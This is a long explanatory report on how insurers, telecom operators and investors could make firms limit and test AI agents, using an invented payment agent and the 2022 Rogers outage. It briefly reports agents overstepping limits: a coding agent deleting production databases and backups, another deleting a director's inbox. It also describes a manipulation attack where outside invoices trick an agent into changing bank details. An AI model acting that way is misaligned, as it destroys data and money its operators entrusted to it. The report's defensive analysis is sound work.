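Suppose the invented company wants cover for thefts through its payment agent. Filling in the application form can itself prompt changes, because someone has to find out which agents the company runs. The insurer can also press for changes through conditions of cover, price, exclusions and the threat of refusing a claim.

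A lower premium encourages a company to adopt a control only if it saves the company more than the control costs. Suppose a successful theft costs $150,000 and has a 4% chance of happening each year, or 1% if someone phones the supplier before any change of bank details takes effect. Leaving aside the insurer's own costs, a fair premium is $6,000 a year without the calls and $1,500 with them. If the calls cost $3,000 a year, the company gains $1,500 by making them. If the insurer charged every company the same premium regardless of controls, this company would save $3,000 by skipping the calls and the insurer would pay for the thefts, so uniform pricing can make firms less careful.

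Early cyber insurers tried to prevent policyholders from neglecting security. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance*, a history of the market's first years, compares three early policies that all excluded losses from a failure to take reasonable steps to maintain and upgrade security. Insurers also refused to cover firms that had not backed up their files, and made policyholders pay the first part of each loss.

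A dishonest company could claim the lower premium without making the calls, and pay $1,500 instead of the $4,500 that an honest company spends on the premium and calls together. But if the insurer discovered the lie after a theft, the company would bear the $150,000 loss itself. With a 4% chance of theft each year, the expected loss is $6,000 a year if the insurer always finds out and $3,000 if it finds out half the time. Lying therefore saves the company money on average only if the insurer detects fewer than half of the false answers behind its claims.

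Insurers sometimes check a firm's answers after a loss. Virima's *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Cyber Insurance* describes a 2022 American case, Travelers v. International Control Services. The insured firm had said that it used multi-factor authentication for all privileged access, but only its firewall had it. According to Virima, a court voided the policy after the firm claimed for a ransomware attack. Virima sells software for keeping inventories of a firm's systems, so it gains if readers worry about inaccurate answers. Such a case may make other firms answer more carefully, but it cannot prevent the original loss, and anyone the firm harmed may go unpaid.

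### Exclusions on file and exclusions in use

Most American business insurers rely on standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk. Three ISO endorsements (amendments to a policy) with a January 2026 edition date remove cover for generative AI. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces their text and describes them as optional. WR Berkley, an American insurer, has written its own broader exclusion.

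| Exclusion | Type of policy | Losses it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Liability for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability | Claims tied to almost any use of AI |

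ISO defines generative AI as a machine-learning model, trained on data, that can "create content or responses", including text and code. This definition would include practically every agent built on a language model. For the exclusion to apply, the loss need only arise out of the AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes) gives the example of a builder who could lose cover for a later claim on the whole project after using AI for a single estimate.

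The ISO forms matter more for agents that control equipment than for the payment agent, because general liability policies don't usually cover money sent to the wrong account. For example, if an agent running a building's heating and cooling caused a water leak and a visitor slipped, CG 40 47 could remove cover for the injury. Berkley's exclusion also applies to a firm's policies and procedures on AI, according to Insurance Journal (2026), so a firm might have no cover if shareholders sued over a badly kept authority map.

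An exclusion leaves a firm uninsured only after someone writes the wording, an insurer files it with state regulators, the regulators allow it, and the insurer attaches it to that firm's policy. When AIG, WR Berkley and Great American made news in November 2025, they were asking regulators for permission to use exclusions. AI Central's newsletter article *The coverage gap* reports that AIG told the Illinois regulator it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the insurance agents' trade association Big “I”, names Great American among the most active filers early in the year. It also warns that insurers often file forms to keep their options open, then apply them to only some customers.

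Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. An insurer that files one form in 40 states may account for 40 of these records, and a form being in force means only that the insurer may use it. Regulators rarely object. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, which relays reporting by The Information, says they approved more than 80% of exclusion requests. Big “I”'s article gives an approval rate of about 41% and a rejection rate under 1%. Its approval rate is probably lower because many filings were still pending.

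There is much less evidence of how many policies contain the exclusions. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. *What construction companies should know*, from the large insurance broker Gallagher, reports that CG 40 47 is "beginning to appear" on policies. Testudo's co-founder predicted that 95% of insurers would use the exclusions immediately, according to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Testudo sells cover for the losses that these forms exclude, so its forecast deserves little weight. Some insurers may avoid the exclusions because customers can switch to a competitor.

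A blanket exclusion applies whether or not an agent has been tested well, so the insurer isn't rewarding anyone for testing. But it does make firms bear their own losses, and a large company that would have to pay a $10 million loss itself has a strong reason to test. A start-up with $200,000 in assets can lose only that much, so it has less reason to test, and its victims may get little compensation. Neither firm will respond to an exclusion it hasn't noticed, and AI Central points out that exclusions arrive in the paperwork of a renewed policy without a separate warning.

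An exclusion with exceptions could come close to requiring an authority map. Analysts at Insuraviews, a company that tracks insurers' filings, forecast that some insurers will restore cover for "disclosed and auditable AI use", Big “I” reports. To qualify, a firm would have to declare its agents and keep records that someone else could check.

### What insurers ask about agents

Cyber insurers have often covered AI explicitly, but with limits. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* warns that a firm with $5 million of cyber cover might have only $500,000 for AI claims. It also describes a gap that particularly affects agents, because cyber policies are generally written on the assumption that an intruder causes the loss. In April 2026 a coding agent at the software company PocketOS used an access token with too many permissions to delete production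 databases and their backups in nine seconds. The agent had valid credentials, so there may have been no event that would trigger such a policy.

Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes a policy for smaller American businesses, available from 1 January 2027. The policy covers an "AI Incident", which includes an agent exceeding its authorised scope, acting without required approval or being manipulated. It can pay for money lost in fraudulent transactions, for the investigation, and for usage charges if an agent gets stuck in a loop.

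Cowbell's definition gives firms a new reason to write an authority map. If the payment agent sends $20,000 and nobody has recorded the $5,000 limit, the company may struggle to show that the agent exceeded its scope. The definition is broad, so the company might still recover the money on other grounds, such as by showing that someone manipulated the agent. But these terms govern whether a claim is paid, and don't require a customer to have a map before buying the policy.

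Some insurers set conditions before they provide cover. Armilla, a specialist AI insurer, tests models for vulnerabilities and assesses the client's risk management against international standards before it commits to cover, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026). It won't cover some uses, including medical diagnostics. AI Central reports that QBE covers fines under the EU's AI Act only for policyholders that can show they comply with the Act's governance rules. AIUC, which arranged the ElevenLabs policy, told Fortune that its prices reflect how safe the tested agent is. Testudo, by contrast, promises customers no invasive audits.

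Much of the other material that circulates as "insurers' requirements" is advice. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the insurance intermediary Acrisure London Wholesale gave brokers nine questions to raise with clients who want explicit AI cover. The invented company could answer them like this:

| Acrisure's question, as Virima reports it | The company's answer |
|---|---|
| How does the firm use AI? | To match and pay suppliers' invoices |
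| How autonomous is it? | It makes payments of up to $5,000 without approval |
| Is there a formal governance framework? | Yes, with a named owner |
| What data can it reach, and with whose consent? | Invoices, orders and suppliers' bank details, all supplied for payment |
| Do contracts address AI use? | Yes, since the last renewal |
| What security controls are in place? | Its own account, a one-hour key and a daily limit |
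| Does the firm rely on outside AI? | Yes, for the model, whose developer must announce changes |
| Could the business manage without it? | Yes, a clerk can take over within a day |
| Does the firm monitor it and review its code before deployment? | Yes, both |

A company could answer all nine of Acrisure's questions truthfully, and probably reassure a broker, yet the two-step theft would still work. Acrisure asks what data the agent can reach but not what it can change, so the dangerous combination of editing bank details and releasing payments never comes up. Acrisure also doesn't ask for adversarial test results, though a careful underwriter might request them under security controls.

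Chubb, one of the world's largest insurers, also publishes questions about AI in a leaflet for risk managers. They mostly concern whether a client's policies would cover a claim, such as whether directors' cover extends to early regulatory investigations. The questions help customers understand their policies, but ignoring them doesn't breach any condition of cover.

Insurers haven't settled how to judge an agent. An executive at the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, quoted by The Royal Gazette, asked whether insurers should price AI liability from past lawsuits or "plug into people's AI systems and stress-test them". Lawsuits are easier to study, but they come years after the events and mostly concern other issues, such as copyright. Li, an actuary at the insurer Amerisure, thinks agents are hard to price because their "audit trail is thin" and their behaviour varies. He writes that after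 an agent deleted the inbox of a director at Meta, it was not straightforward to reconstruct what it had done and why.

### When one model fails everywhere

Even an insurer that tests every client has a problem if the clients all depend on the same model. Insurance normally works because losses are mostly independent, so good and bad luck average out. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $100,000. It expects about 100 claims a year, totaling $10 million. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is about 10 claims, so the total will rarely exceed $13 million.

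Now suppose all the risk comes from a flaw in one shared model, with a 1% chance per year of hitting all 10,000 firms together. The expected loss is still $10 million a year, but the insurer would owe $1 billion in one year out of 100 and nothing in the rest. AI Central reports that Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company. He was more worried about one provider's mistake producing thousands of claims at once.

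This limits how far an insurer can reward good controls. If each firm has a 0.5% chance of a loss from its own mistakes and a 0.5% chance from the shared flaw, a careful firm that halves the first risk lowers its expected loss from $1,000 to $750. If losses were independent, that could earn it a discount of about 25%. But the insurer also has to keep about $1 billion available for the shared flaw. If that costs 5% a year, it adds $5,000 to each premium. The careful firm then pays $5,750 instead of $6,000, a discount of only 4%, which may not justify the effort.

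Some controls reduce the shared risk too. A phone call before any change of bank details works whichever model the attacker has fooled. If half of the 10,000 firms had reliable controls of this kind outside the model, the worst case would fall to $500 million and the insurer would need half as much capital. It could pass that saving on to those firms, up to $5,000 each. An insurer should therefore value such controls well above a better score on a test of the model. The saving shrinks if the firms all buy the control from one software company, because that product can also fail at all of them.

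Some insurers also cap their AI cover or exclude events in which one failure affects many customers, according to Infosecurity Magazine. This protects the insurer but leaves its customers without cover in the worst case.

Nobody knows how large that case could be. AIUC's report *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes insurers' exposure to agents as largely unpriced, and over 90% of it may sit in conventional policies not designed for agents, according to Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Virima says the report models a severe event costing about $100 billion as a stress scenario, not a forecast. By comparison, US cyber premiums totaled about $9.1 billion in 2024, though other kinds of insurance would share the loss. AIUC benefits from alarm about gaps in ordinary policies. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI were among the report's co-authors, so it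 drew on their expertise but isn't independent of the AI industry.

### Did insurers spread multi-factor authentication?

People who expect insurers to make agents safer usually point to multi-factor authentication, the precedent Observer cites. Their argument is that insurers required this control, that the requirement made more firms adopt it, and that adoption reduced losses.

The first is believable, because the Travelers case shows that at least one large insurer had asked about multi-factor authentication by 2022 and contested a claim over the answer.

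The second is harder to establish, and Observer offers no evidence for it. Firms had other reasons to adopt the control in the same years, since ransomware was in the news and software suppliers were urging customers to switch it on. As with certified suppliers, the firms that buy cyber insurance may be more careful to begin with.

A better comparison is between firms with different renewal dates. Suppose an insurer introduces the condition on 1 July. Firms that renew in June can wait almost a year, while those that renew in July must comply at once. The two groups should otherwise be similar, so a jump in adoption among the July firms would be good evidence that the condition caused it. Comparing the groups' claims over the next year would also show whether the condition reduced losses. Insurers have the data for such a study, but firms that renewed early to escape the condition would bias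 the results.

Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023) studied the third claim directly in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, using a large set of Microsoft business accounts that showed suspicious activity. They combined manual account reviews with a statistical method for estimating totals from partial counts, and looked separately at accounts whose passwords had leaked. Dedicated apps and codes sent by text message both protected accounts much better than a password alone, and the apps did better than text messages.

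The result is plausible because a thief with only a stolen password lacks the second proof of identity. But Meyer and colleagues worked at Microsoft, which sells these products, and the accounts were not randomly assigned to use the control. An administrator who turns it on may also remove old accounts and fix other weaknesses. The study measured account takeovers, not insurance claims, and attackers who can't log in may exploit a software flaw instead. A firm that uses the control only on its firewall, as in the Travelers case, gets much less of the benefit than an insurer would expect from a "yes" on the form.

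Market totals can't show whether multi-factor authentication worked either. Reported cyber claims in the US rose by almost 40% in 2024, to nearly 50,000, according to Insurance Business' *The cyber market is still working out AI coverage*. But attacks may have increased, firms may have reported more of them, and losses might have been higher without multi-factor authentication.

### Why insurers may not insist

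In the same year, premiums fell by 7%. Virima, citing the rating agency AM Best, reports that prices fell for eight quarters in a row through early 2026. When insurers compete for customers like this, one that demands a month of testing can lose a client to a competitor that asks only for a signature. Testudo's promise of no invasive audits suggests that some sellers expect customers to choose policies based on convenience.

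Rising claims should eventually make insurers stricter. The same AM Best report put claims at 53% of premiums in 2025, the second annual increase. That left 47% for expenses and profit, so insurers probably felt only modest pressure to turn customers away. Insurers may become strict only after a run of heavy losses, when much of the harm has already happened.

A second weakness is that insurers rely on unverified answers. How well the threat of refusing a claim deters false answers depends on how often insurers check, as the earlier calculation shows. The threat also doesn't deter firms that give false answers unknowingly, as some may if they have lost track of their agents. Armilla's practice of testing first is more reliable but costs more, and the premium on a small policy may not cover the extra cost.

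The third weakness is the shortage of loss data. An insurer with 1,000 agent policies and a 1% annual loss rate sees about ten claims a year, too few to tell which controls worked. It can pool claims with other insurers or wait several years for more, but by then the agents will be different. Insurers point out that cyber cover also began with little loss data, and that they priced it from scenarios and assessments of each client's exposure until claims accumulated. That is a fair reason to start selling policies now, but it gives little reason to think that early prices will separate safe agents from dangerous ones.

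### What carries over to agents

Multi-factor authentication suited insurers because it works much the same way in every firm. An insurer can describe it in a sentence and check it with a login attempt. Some controls on agents are nearly as simple to describe and check, such as a separate account for each agent, a spending limit enforced by software outside the model, and a hold on changes to bank details. An insurer could require these without knowing much about how the agent works.

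An authority map or a red-team report is harder to make a condition of cover than multi-factor authentication, because maps have no standard form and a model update can make a report out of date. The systems that cyber insurers cover also change, but multi-factor authentication keeps working when a firm updates its email software. An insurer that relied on a red-team report would need to be told about important changes during the policy year and be able to ask for another test.

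The insurer could also replace broad questions with narrow ones, such as "Can any agent both change a supplier's bank details and release a payment?" That question has a definite answer, which a tester could check in a copy of the payments system, whereas almost any applicant could say yes to "Do you have an AI governance framework?" A large insurer could do the testing itself for its biggest clients. For small policies the cost would have to be shared, and insurers have already joined PACT AI, a group that promotes independent verification of AI systems.

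## Telecoms: operators' requirements for agents and network suppliers

A question about bank details and payments suits an agent that handles invoices. A phone company needs to ask different questions, because some of its agents deal with one customer at a time while others can change equipment that serves millions of customers.

### Agents for customers and agents for the network

A customer-service agent might explain a bill, change a tariff or move a phone number to a new SIM card. Moving the number is the most dangerous of these, because a thief who persuades the agent to do it receives the victim's calls and text messages, including any login codes from a bank. The operator can require proof of identity from outside the conversation, such as a passport shown in a shop. It can also send a warning to the old SIM and wait a few hours before making the swap, though the wait is hard on honest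 customers who have just lost their phones. A daily cap on swaps would slow a mass attack but wouldn't protect a customer who is targeted individually.

NGMN's *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), guidance from an alliance of mobile operators, describes network agents that repair faults, adjust radio equipment and maintain the quality of a particular service, such as mobile payments at a stadium. Deutsche Telekom and Google began working together on RAN Guardian, an agent for the radio network, in March 2025, according to TelecomLead's *GSMA Intelligence*. Most operators are at level 2 or 3 on the industry's 0-to-5 scale of network autonomy, and people still make the major decisions. Operators want to reach level 4, where agents handle even complex faults within set policies and people deal with the exceptions.

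A network agent can do great damage even when no thief is involved, so its limits have to cover how much it can change at once and how quickly engineers can undo the change.

The two kinds of agent may also be linked. In NGMN's example of fault repair, a coordinating agent interprets a customer's incident ticket and passes tasks to agents for the radio and core networks. Outsiders can write tickets, just as they can write invoices, so the authority map should record that a ticket can influence an agent with access to live equipment. NGMN wants software to check each request before the policy engine processes it, and to check the resulting command before it reaches the network.

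### The Rogers outage of July 2022

An outage at Rogers, a large Canadian operator, illustrates what the limits on a network agent would have to cover, although no AI agent caused it. This account comes from Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review that Canada's telecoms regulator published.

On 8 July 2022 Rogers was in the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade to its core network, which routes traffic for its mobile and fixed-line services. While tidying the configuration of the distribution routers, which connect customers' traffic to the core, staff deleted a filter. The distribution routers then flooded the core routers with routing information. The core routers had no overload limit and crashed within minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, and Rogers needed about 26 hours to restore it fully.

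Rogers originally rated the upgrade as high risk. After the earlier phases went well, its risk-assessment algorithm downgraded the sixth phase to low risk, so staff didn't have to get higher-level approval or test the change in a laboratory.

Rogers' repairs were slow because its engineers' tools depended on the network that had failed. Remote staff couldn't reach the management network, which gives access to equipment for troubleshooting. They also struggled to contact each other because they used Rogers phones, so the company had to send them SIM cards from other operators. Rogers had made several changes in the same maintenance window, and staff didn't know which one to undo. They took about 14 hours to find the cause.

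An authority map for a network agent could address each of these weaknesses. The entries below are invented:

| Limit | Example entry | Weakness at Rogers |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment changed at once | Ten radio sites, then a one-hour wait; no changes to routers that the whole core depends on | A change to the distribution routers brought down the core |
| Change window | 1 a.m. to 4 a.m., one change at a time | Several changes in one window made the cause harder to find |
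| Tests before a change | A laboratory test for any change to a route filter, whatever its risk rating | The low rating removed the need for a test |
| Rollback | Equipment returns to its old settings unless an engineer confirms the new ones within ten minutes | Staff didn't know which change to reverse |
| Means of recovery | No power to alter the management network, saved settings or logs | The management network relied on the core |

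The map should limit the number of customers who would lose service if a change went wrong, as well as the number of sites. A limit on sites alone isn't enough, because the core routers failed although nobody had changed them. All agents need to share one count, as with the payment agent's daily total.

Fast rollback can matter more than limiting how many customers a change affects. If all 12 million Rogers customers had been without service for the full 26 hours, they would have lost 312 million customer-hours. Confining the same failure to 1% of customers would have reduced the loss to about 3 million, and undoing the change for everyone after ten minutes would have reduced it to 2 million. The 312 million figure is too high because service came back gradually, and customer-hours don't capture the harm of a failed emergency call. Making changes in a quiet-hours window also helps much less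 if rollback is slow. The Rogers failure began at 4:58 a.m., when few people were using their phones, but lasted through the whole working day.

Automatic rollback works only if the equipment can restore its settings without instructions from the failed network. The agent's stop switch also needs a separate connection, because an engineer's command to stop the agent won't arrive if it has to travel over the network the agent has just broken. After the outage, Rogers built a separate management network and bought backup connections from other companies.

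The lowered risk rating also shows a danger in extending an agent's authority because of its past success. NGMN recommends a trust score, so that an agent that consistently performs well can be given more autonomy. Rogers' algorithm similarly lowered the risk rating because earlier phases of the upgrade had succeeded. But even if the phases had all been alike, five successes in a row would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45). They were not alike, so the earlier successes were even weaker evidence that deleting the filter was safe. Likewise, adjusting 1,000 antennas without trouble is little evidence that an agent can handle routers. Operators should keep a separate score for each type of action and always require a test for some changes. NGMN's guidance is compatible with this, because it suggests an additional human approval or certification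 step for critical changes.

### What the industry has published about agents

NGMN's guidance, dated 11 August 2026, comes closest to a joint statement of what operators want from agents. Each agent should have a provable identity, a narrow role and short-lived access. Operators should test each agent in a sandbox before it joins other agents, and check its proposed changes on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network. If someone uses the kill switch, the agent should shut down in an orderly way that protects the live network and saves the logs.

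NGMN's guidance covers both authority and tests, but it doesn't bind suppliers. NGMN asks them to provide "verifiable evidence of agent behaviour, safety and interoperability", but says it doesn't intend to prescribe how other organisations work. In the legal notice, it tells readers not to design products based on the document. NGMN also lists what the industry still lacks, including detailed frameworks for certifying and testing agents. An operator that wanted its contracts to require a standard test of network agents would therefore have trouble finding one.

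TM Forum, an industry association of operators and suppliers, has concentrated on demonstrations. Its *If you cannot trust the agent, you cannot scale autonomy* describes a project in which only approved agents can operate, software checks every action against a policy, and the system keeps evidence of critical decisions. Patricia Díez Muñoz, a security director at Telefónica, supports the project because operators need to verify who is acting, control what is allowed and prove what happened. The team demonstrated the system in 2026 and won an award, but TM Forum does not report how many forbidden actions the system stopped. The project aims to bring agents into live use within hours, which leaves little time for anything except automated tests, so their quality would matter a great deal.

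A second project deals with customer accounts. TM Forum's *The Essential Framework for Telecom Agentic AI* (2026) is a draft by a group led by SK Telecom that includes Deutsche Telekom and Telefónica. According to TM Forum, the group wants agents to act on customer and billing systems only with the right authorisation, policy controls and oversight by the subscriber. For a SIM swap, subscriber oversight could mean requiring the customer to confirm the request through a separate channel.

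According to TechAfrica News (2026), TM Forum is also developing a common language for writing agent policies that software can read and apply without human involvement. If operators adopted it, a supplier could deliver an agent with its authority map in a form that the operator's systems could enforce, though the operator would still have to set the limits.

GSMA, the global association of mobile operators, has a longer list of security controls but makes fewer demands. Its *Baseline Security Controls* (2025) is a voluntary checklist on which operators rate themselves from 0 to 5, and GSMA doesn't require them to hand over the results. An operator can give itself a 1 for a control once it has compared its practice with that control and planned improvements. The checklist is for operators, not suppliers. None of its 15 groups of technical controls is specifically about AI agents, although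 controls on managing the core network could apply to them. GSMA's *Agentic AI in Telecom* says a working group is writing a guide to the threats agents pose, with templates that members can reuse.

The European standards body ETSI issued EN 304 223, a security standard for AI, in December 2025. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes it as setting minimum requirements for everyone in the AI supply chain, from development to the end of a system's life. Its entry in the Estonian standards catalogue, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation behind the standard. A supplier has to comply only if a contract or some other rule requires it. Because the standard covers AI in every industry, an operator that cites it would still have to decide how many sites an agent can change and test those limits on its own network.

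None of these documents alone obliges a supplier to limit an agent's authority or test the agent, but an operator can make any of them a requirement by writing it into a purchase contract. Such contracts are often private, so the public guidance doesn't show how many operators already do this.

Operators and suppliers at least agree on the principle that agents need limits. Nektaria Efthymiou, a network and security director at BT Group, says in TM Forum's *Agents of Change Report* that operators need guardrails before they can scale up agents, because the AI is "sitting in the heart of the network". *Securing AI in mobile networks*, from the equipment supplier Ericsson, repeats OWASP's advice to apply least privilege to agents, limiting both their access and their autonomy to what they need. A supplier that publishes this advice would find it awkward to refuse a customer who wrote it into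 a contract.

### How the industry already tests network equipment

Operators have a precedent for checking suppliers' products in the Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS). GSMA runs this voluntary scheme with 3GPP, the organisation that writes the technical standards for mobile networks. It combines an audit of the supplier with a test of the product:

1. Auditors examine how the supplier develops its products and maintains them after sale, and compare this with GSMA's requirements.
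2. If the audit goes well, the supplier can show the report to customers or use it to start a product evaluation.
3. The supplier tells an accredited laboratory which of the audited processes it used for the product, and provides evidence.
4. The laboratory tests the product against 3GPP's security specifications for that type of equipment.
5. The laboratory writes an evaluation report and gives it to the supplier.

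GSMA's *FS.15 NESAS Development and Lifecycle Assessment Methodology* (2020) explains how the audit leads into the product test, and GSMA's *FS.13 v2.1* (2022) sets out which documents govern each part. In NESAS, 3GPP writes the product tests and separate laboratories run them, whereas AIUC largely does this work itself for AIUC-1.

The last step is a weakness because the supplier decides whether customers see the evaluation report. Commsrisk, a website about telecoms risk, criticises this arrangement. If a supplier shows no report, an operator can't tell whether the product did badly or never went to a laboratory. An operator that has other suppliers to choose from can solve this by refusing to buy without the full report.

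In a presentation, GSMA (2023) described NESAS, which it organises, as "accepted and funded by industry". The scheme is voluntary, so each operator decides how much weight to give the results. A pass shows that a product met the specifications, but not that evaluated products have fewer vulnerabilities or cause fewer outages than others. Comparing the number of flaws reported in evaluated and unevaluated products could mislead, as it could with AIUC-1, because closer examination uncovers more flaws.

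A product test also wouldn't have prevented the Rogers outage. A laboratory can confirm that a router offers an overload limit, but it was up to Rogers to switch it on. The gap between a product as tested and as used is wider for agents, as it was for the bank that connected a certified agent to its own systems.

The scheme would also be hard to copy for agents because 3GPP's equipment tests rely on standards that define what the equipment must do. No such standards define what an agent must do, and NGMN reports that the industry is still debating how to measure whether an autonomous network is trustworthy. NGMN also warns that an agent that keeps learning after deployment may no longer pass a certification it passed earlier. The supplier audit would be easier to adapt, since an auditor could check how the supplier tests a new model, how much notice it gives customers before an update, and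 whether they can return to the old version.

For the product test, an operator could start by recreating Rogers' mistake in a copy of its network. The tester would ask the agent to tidy up the configuration of the distribution routers, then check whether it tries to delete the filter and whether the surrounding software blocks the deletion until someone has tested it. The tester would then delete the filter by hand and check whether engineers can still reach the routers and stop the agent. The copy has to reproduce the limit on how much routing information the core routers can handle, or the deletion will look harmless.

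## Investors: due diligence, shareholder votes and the sale of AI shares

A phone company can refuse to connect an agent it distrusts to its network, but an investor can act only indirectly, through its stake in the company that builds or runs the agent. The investor's options also depend on whether that company develops AI, as Anthropic does, or is a bank or retailer that only deploys agents.

Investors in an AI developer have good reason to ask about security tests, because the company's value depends on customers trusting its models, and one flaw can affect every customer at once. A retailer's shareholders have less reason to ask. If the invented payment agent lost $150,000 to theft at a retailer that makes $10 billion a year in profit, the loss would be 0.0015% of that profit. Those shareholders should care mainly about agents that could shut the shops or the website for days, and about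 flaws that could hit many of the companies they invest in at the same time.

### What each investor can ask for

The tools in this table run from the mildest to the most drastic.

| Tool | Company that builds AI | Company that deploys agents |
|---|---|---|
| Questions before investing | A venture fund can ask for test reports in confidence; a buyer of listed shares gets the prospectus | A private-equity buyer can ask for the authority map; a buyer of listed shares gets the annual report |
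| Contract terms and board seats | Common for early investors, rare for those who buy after a listing | A private-equity owner can instruct the company |
| Private engagement | Large shareholders can question the board | The same |
| Votes | Weak where founders hold special shares | Often stronger, because one vote per share is more usual |
| Refusal to hold | Matters most while the company is selling new shares | Matters little unless the company needs new capital |

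Selling shares is the most drastic tool a fund has, but it is not always the most effective, because the sale may have little effect on a large listed company.

A venture fund can plausibly demand both an authority map and a test report. Before investing $5 million in the supplier of the payment agent, it could read the authority map, hire a tester to try the two-step theft, and hold back its money until the supplier blocks unconfirmed changes of bank details. With a board seat, it could ask for the retest a year later. But the fund can lose at most its $5 million, even if the agent costs customers $50 million, and a month of testing gives rivals a month to sign up customers. A private-equity firm that owns a whole retailer has more power and a stronger incentive, since it can order the work and bears much of any loss itself.

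Published guidance for private funds shows little of what the funds ask in due diligence. Altiorem's *AI in your portfolio* reports that frameworks from the Institutional Limited Partners Association, whose members invest in private funds, and from Reframe Venture cover broadly the same main AI risks. Each fund still has to turn those risks into questions. ImpactAlpha's *Beyond the hype* argues that AI applications with clear boundaries of "intent, consent, and responsibility" are better placed to earn trust, which is closer to an authority map, but it offers this as advice on which companies to back. Because due diligence is confidential, outsiders can't count how many funds have asked to see such boundaries in writing.

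Shareholders in listed companies also face a legal obstacle to seeing security test reports. In the United States, Regulation FD generally stops a listed company from giving important non-public information to selected shareholders unless they agree to keep it confidential. A fund that agrees must avoid trading on what it learned, so a fund that trades every day may prefer not to see the report. Publishing the whole report would give all shareholders the same information, but it would also show criminals which attacks work. The company may also have promised its AI supplier confidentiality, and a US bank generally can't reveal what its examiners found.

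A company could still publish a summary stating how many of its agents can move money, the highest transfer limit, when an outsider last tested the agents and how many serious faults remain open. Some companies would first have to collect this information. The AI Company Data Initiative's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), which is based on a survey of companies, found that many were experimenting with AI faster than they were formalising accountability and oversight.

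### What large funds have asked for

Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, published one of the more demanding positions in 2023. In *Responsible artificial intelligence*, Tangen and Smith Ihenacho hold boards accountable for AI and want companies to explain how they designed, trained and tested their systems. They also want independent verification, regular audits and extra controls for systems that pose particularly severe risks. A company that met these expectations would have outsiders test its agents, but the text doesn't mention agents or say what an audit should cover.

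More recent expectations mostly concern oversight. EY's *Five ways boards can respond to investor expectations on AI* draws on conversations in late 2025 with people responsible for shareholder engagement at institutions with $55 trillion in assets. They wanted boards to explain how they govern AI, who is accountable and how directors learn about it. Thomas Abrams, who works on human rights and governance at the investor network PRI, reports that the pension provider Scottish Widows asks for board oversight and internal controls. He says a framework from the pension fund Railpen turns broad principles into expectations on governance, risk management and disclosure. Railpen's *Navigating AI* (2026) adds a tool for comparing companies, which could at least help the fund decide where to ask harder questions.

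In October 2026 investors with more than $11 trillion in assets jointly asked companies for published AI principles and policies, board oversight, evidence of implementation and assessments of impact. *What do investors believe about AI?* (Caldecott, 2026), by the director of the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group, reports the request. A company could offer a red-team report as evidence of implementation, but it could instead offer a training course and a committee's minutes.

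Of these five sets of expectations, only the Norwegian fund's clearly calls for outside checks of the AI itself. The other four, as EY, Abrams and Caldecott describe them, concern general oversight. None of the five specifically addresses what an agent may do.

Large funds have practical reasons to keep their requirements general. The Norwegian fund owns shares in about 7,200 companies, according to a Reuters report carried by WDEZ. An analyst who spent one working day on each company's agents would need about 33 years to review them all. The fund uses language models to screen new holdings within 24 hours, but it uses them to search public information for problems such as corruption or forced labour. That search is unlikely to show what payments a retailer's agents are permitted to make, because companies are unlikely to publish such details.

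The fund also owns only about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. If it spends $50,000 persuading a company to fix an agent and prevents a $1 million loss, a 1.5% stake in that company saves the fund $15,000. Investors who together own 20% would save $200,000, which is a good reason to act jointly. But every member of a coalition has to accept the wording of a demand, and wording that suits all of them will probably be vague.

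### Caldecott's case for writing beliefs down

Caldecott thinks the underlying cause of the vagueness is that few investors have worked out what they believe about AI, and fewer have written it down. At a large investor conference in October, he heard many calls for AI policies and closer oversight, but very little about what the policies should say. He says beliefs help determine what an investor asks of a company, how it votes and whether it should own the shares. Seven companies closely tied to AI make up about a fifth of the MSCI World share index, so an investor who tracks the index has a large investment in AI whether or not it has thought about the question.

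He published the article with a research note from Silicon Boundaries, a project he runs with Jakob Thomä of Theia Finance Labs. A silicon boundary is a threshold beyond which AI's contribution to social instability outweighs its benefits. *Silicon Boundaries* (Thomä and Caldecott, 2026) traces the idea to September 2025. The idea draws on planetary boundaries, the environmental limits beyond which damage may become irreversible. The range below the thresholds is a "safe operating space", which society can enlarge through training and regulation. Under the framework, using too little AI also does harm, because society forgoes benefits and investors lose money on unused capacity.

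Two risks define four scenarios. Transition risk is the chance that AI investments lose value, and societal risk is the chance that AI pushes society past its boundaries.

| | Low societal risk | High societal risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Low transition risk** | Goldilocks | Gilded Cage |
| **High transition risk** | Luddite | Icarus |

The research note contains fifteen questions with two possible answers each, so investors could hold 32,768 different sets of beliefs. Caldecott expects most investors to fall near one of seven types, such as "safety first" investors, whose top concerns are catastrophe and loss of control, or "growth first" investors, who fear moving too slowly. One question is whether leading developers should submit to independent audit. An investor who answered yes would have a reason to ask for test reports.

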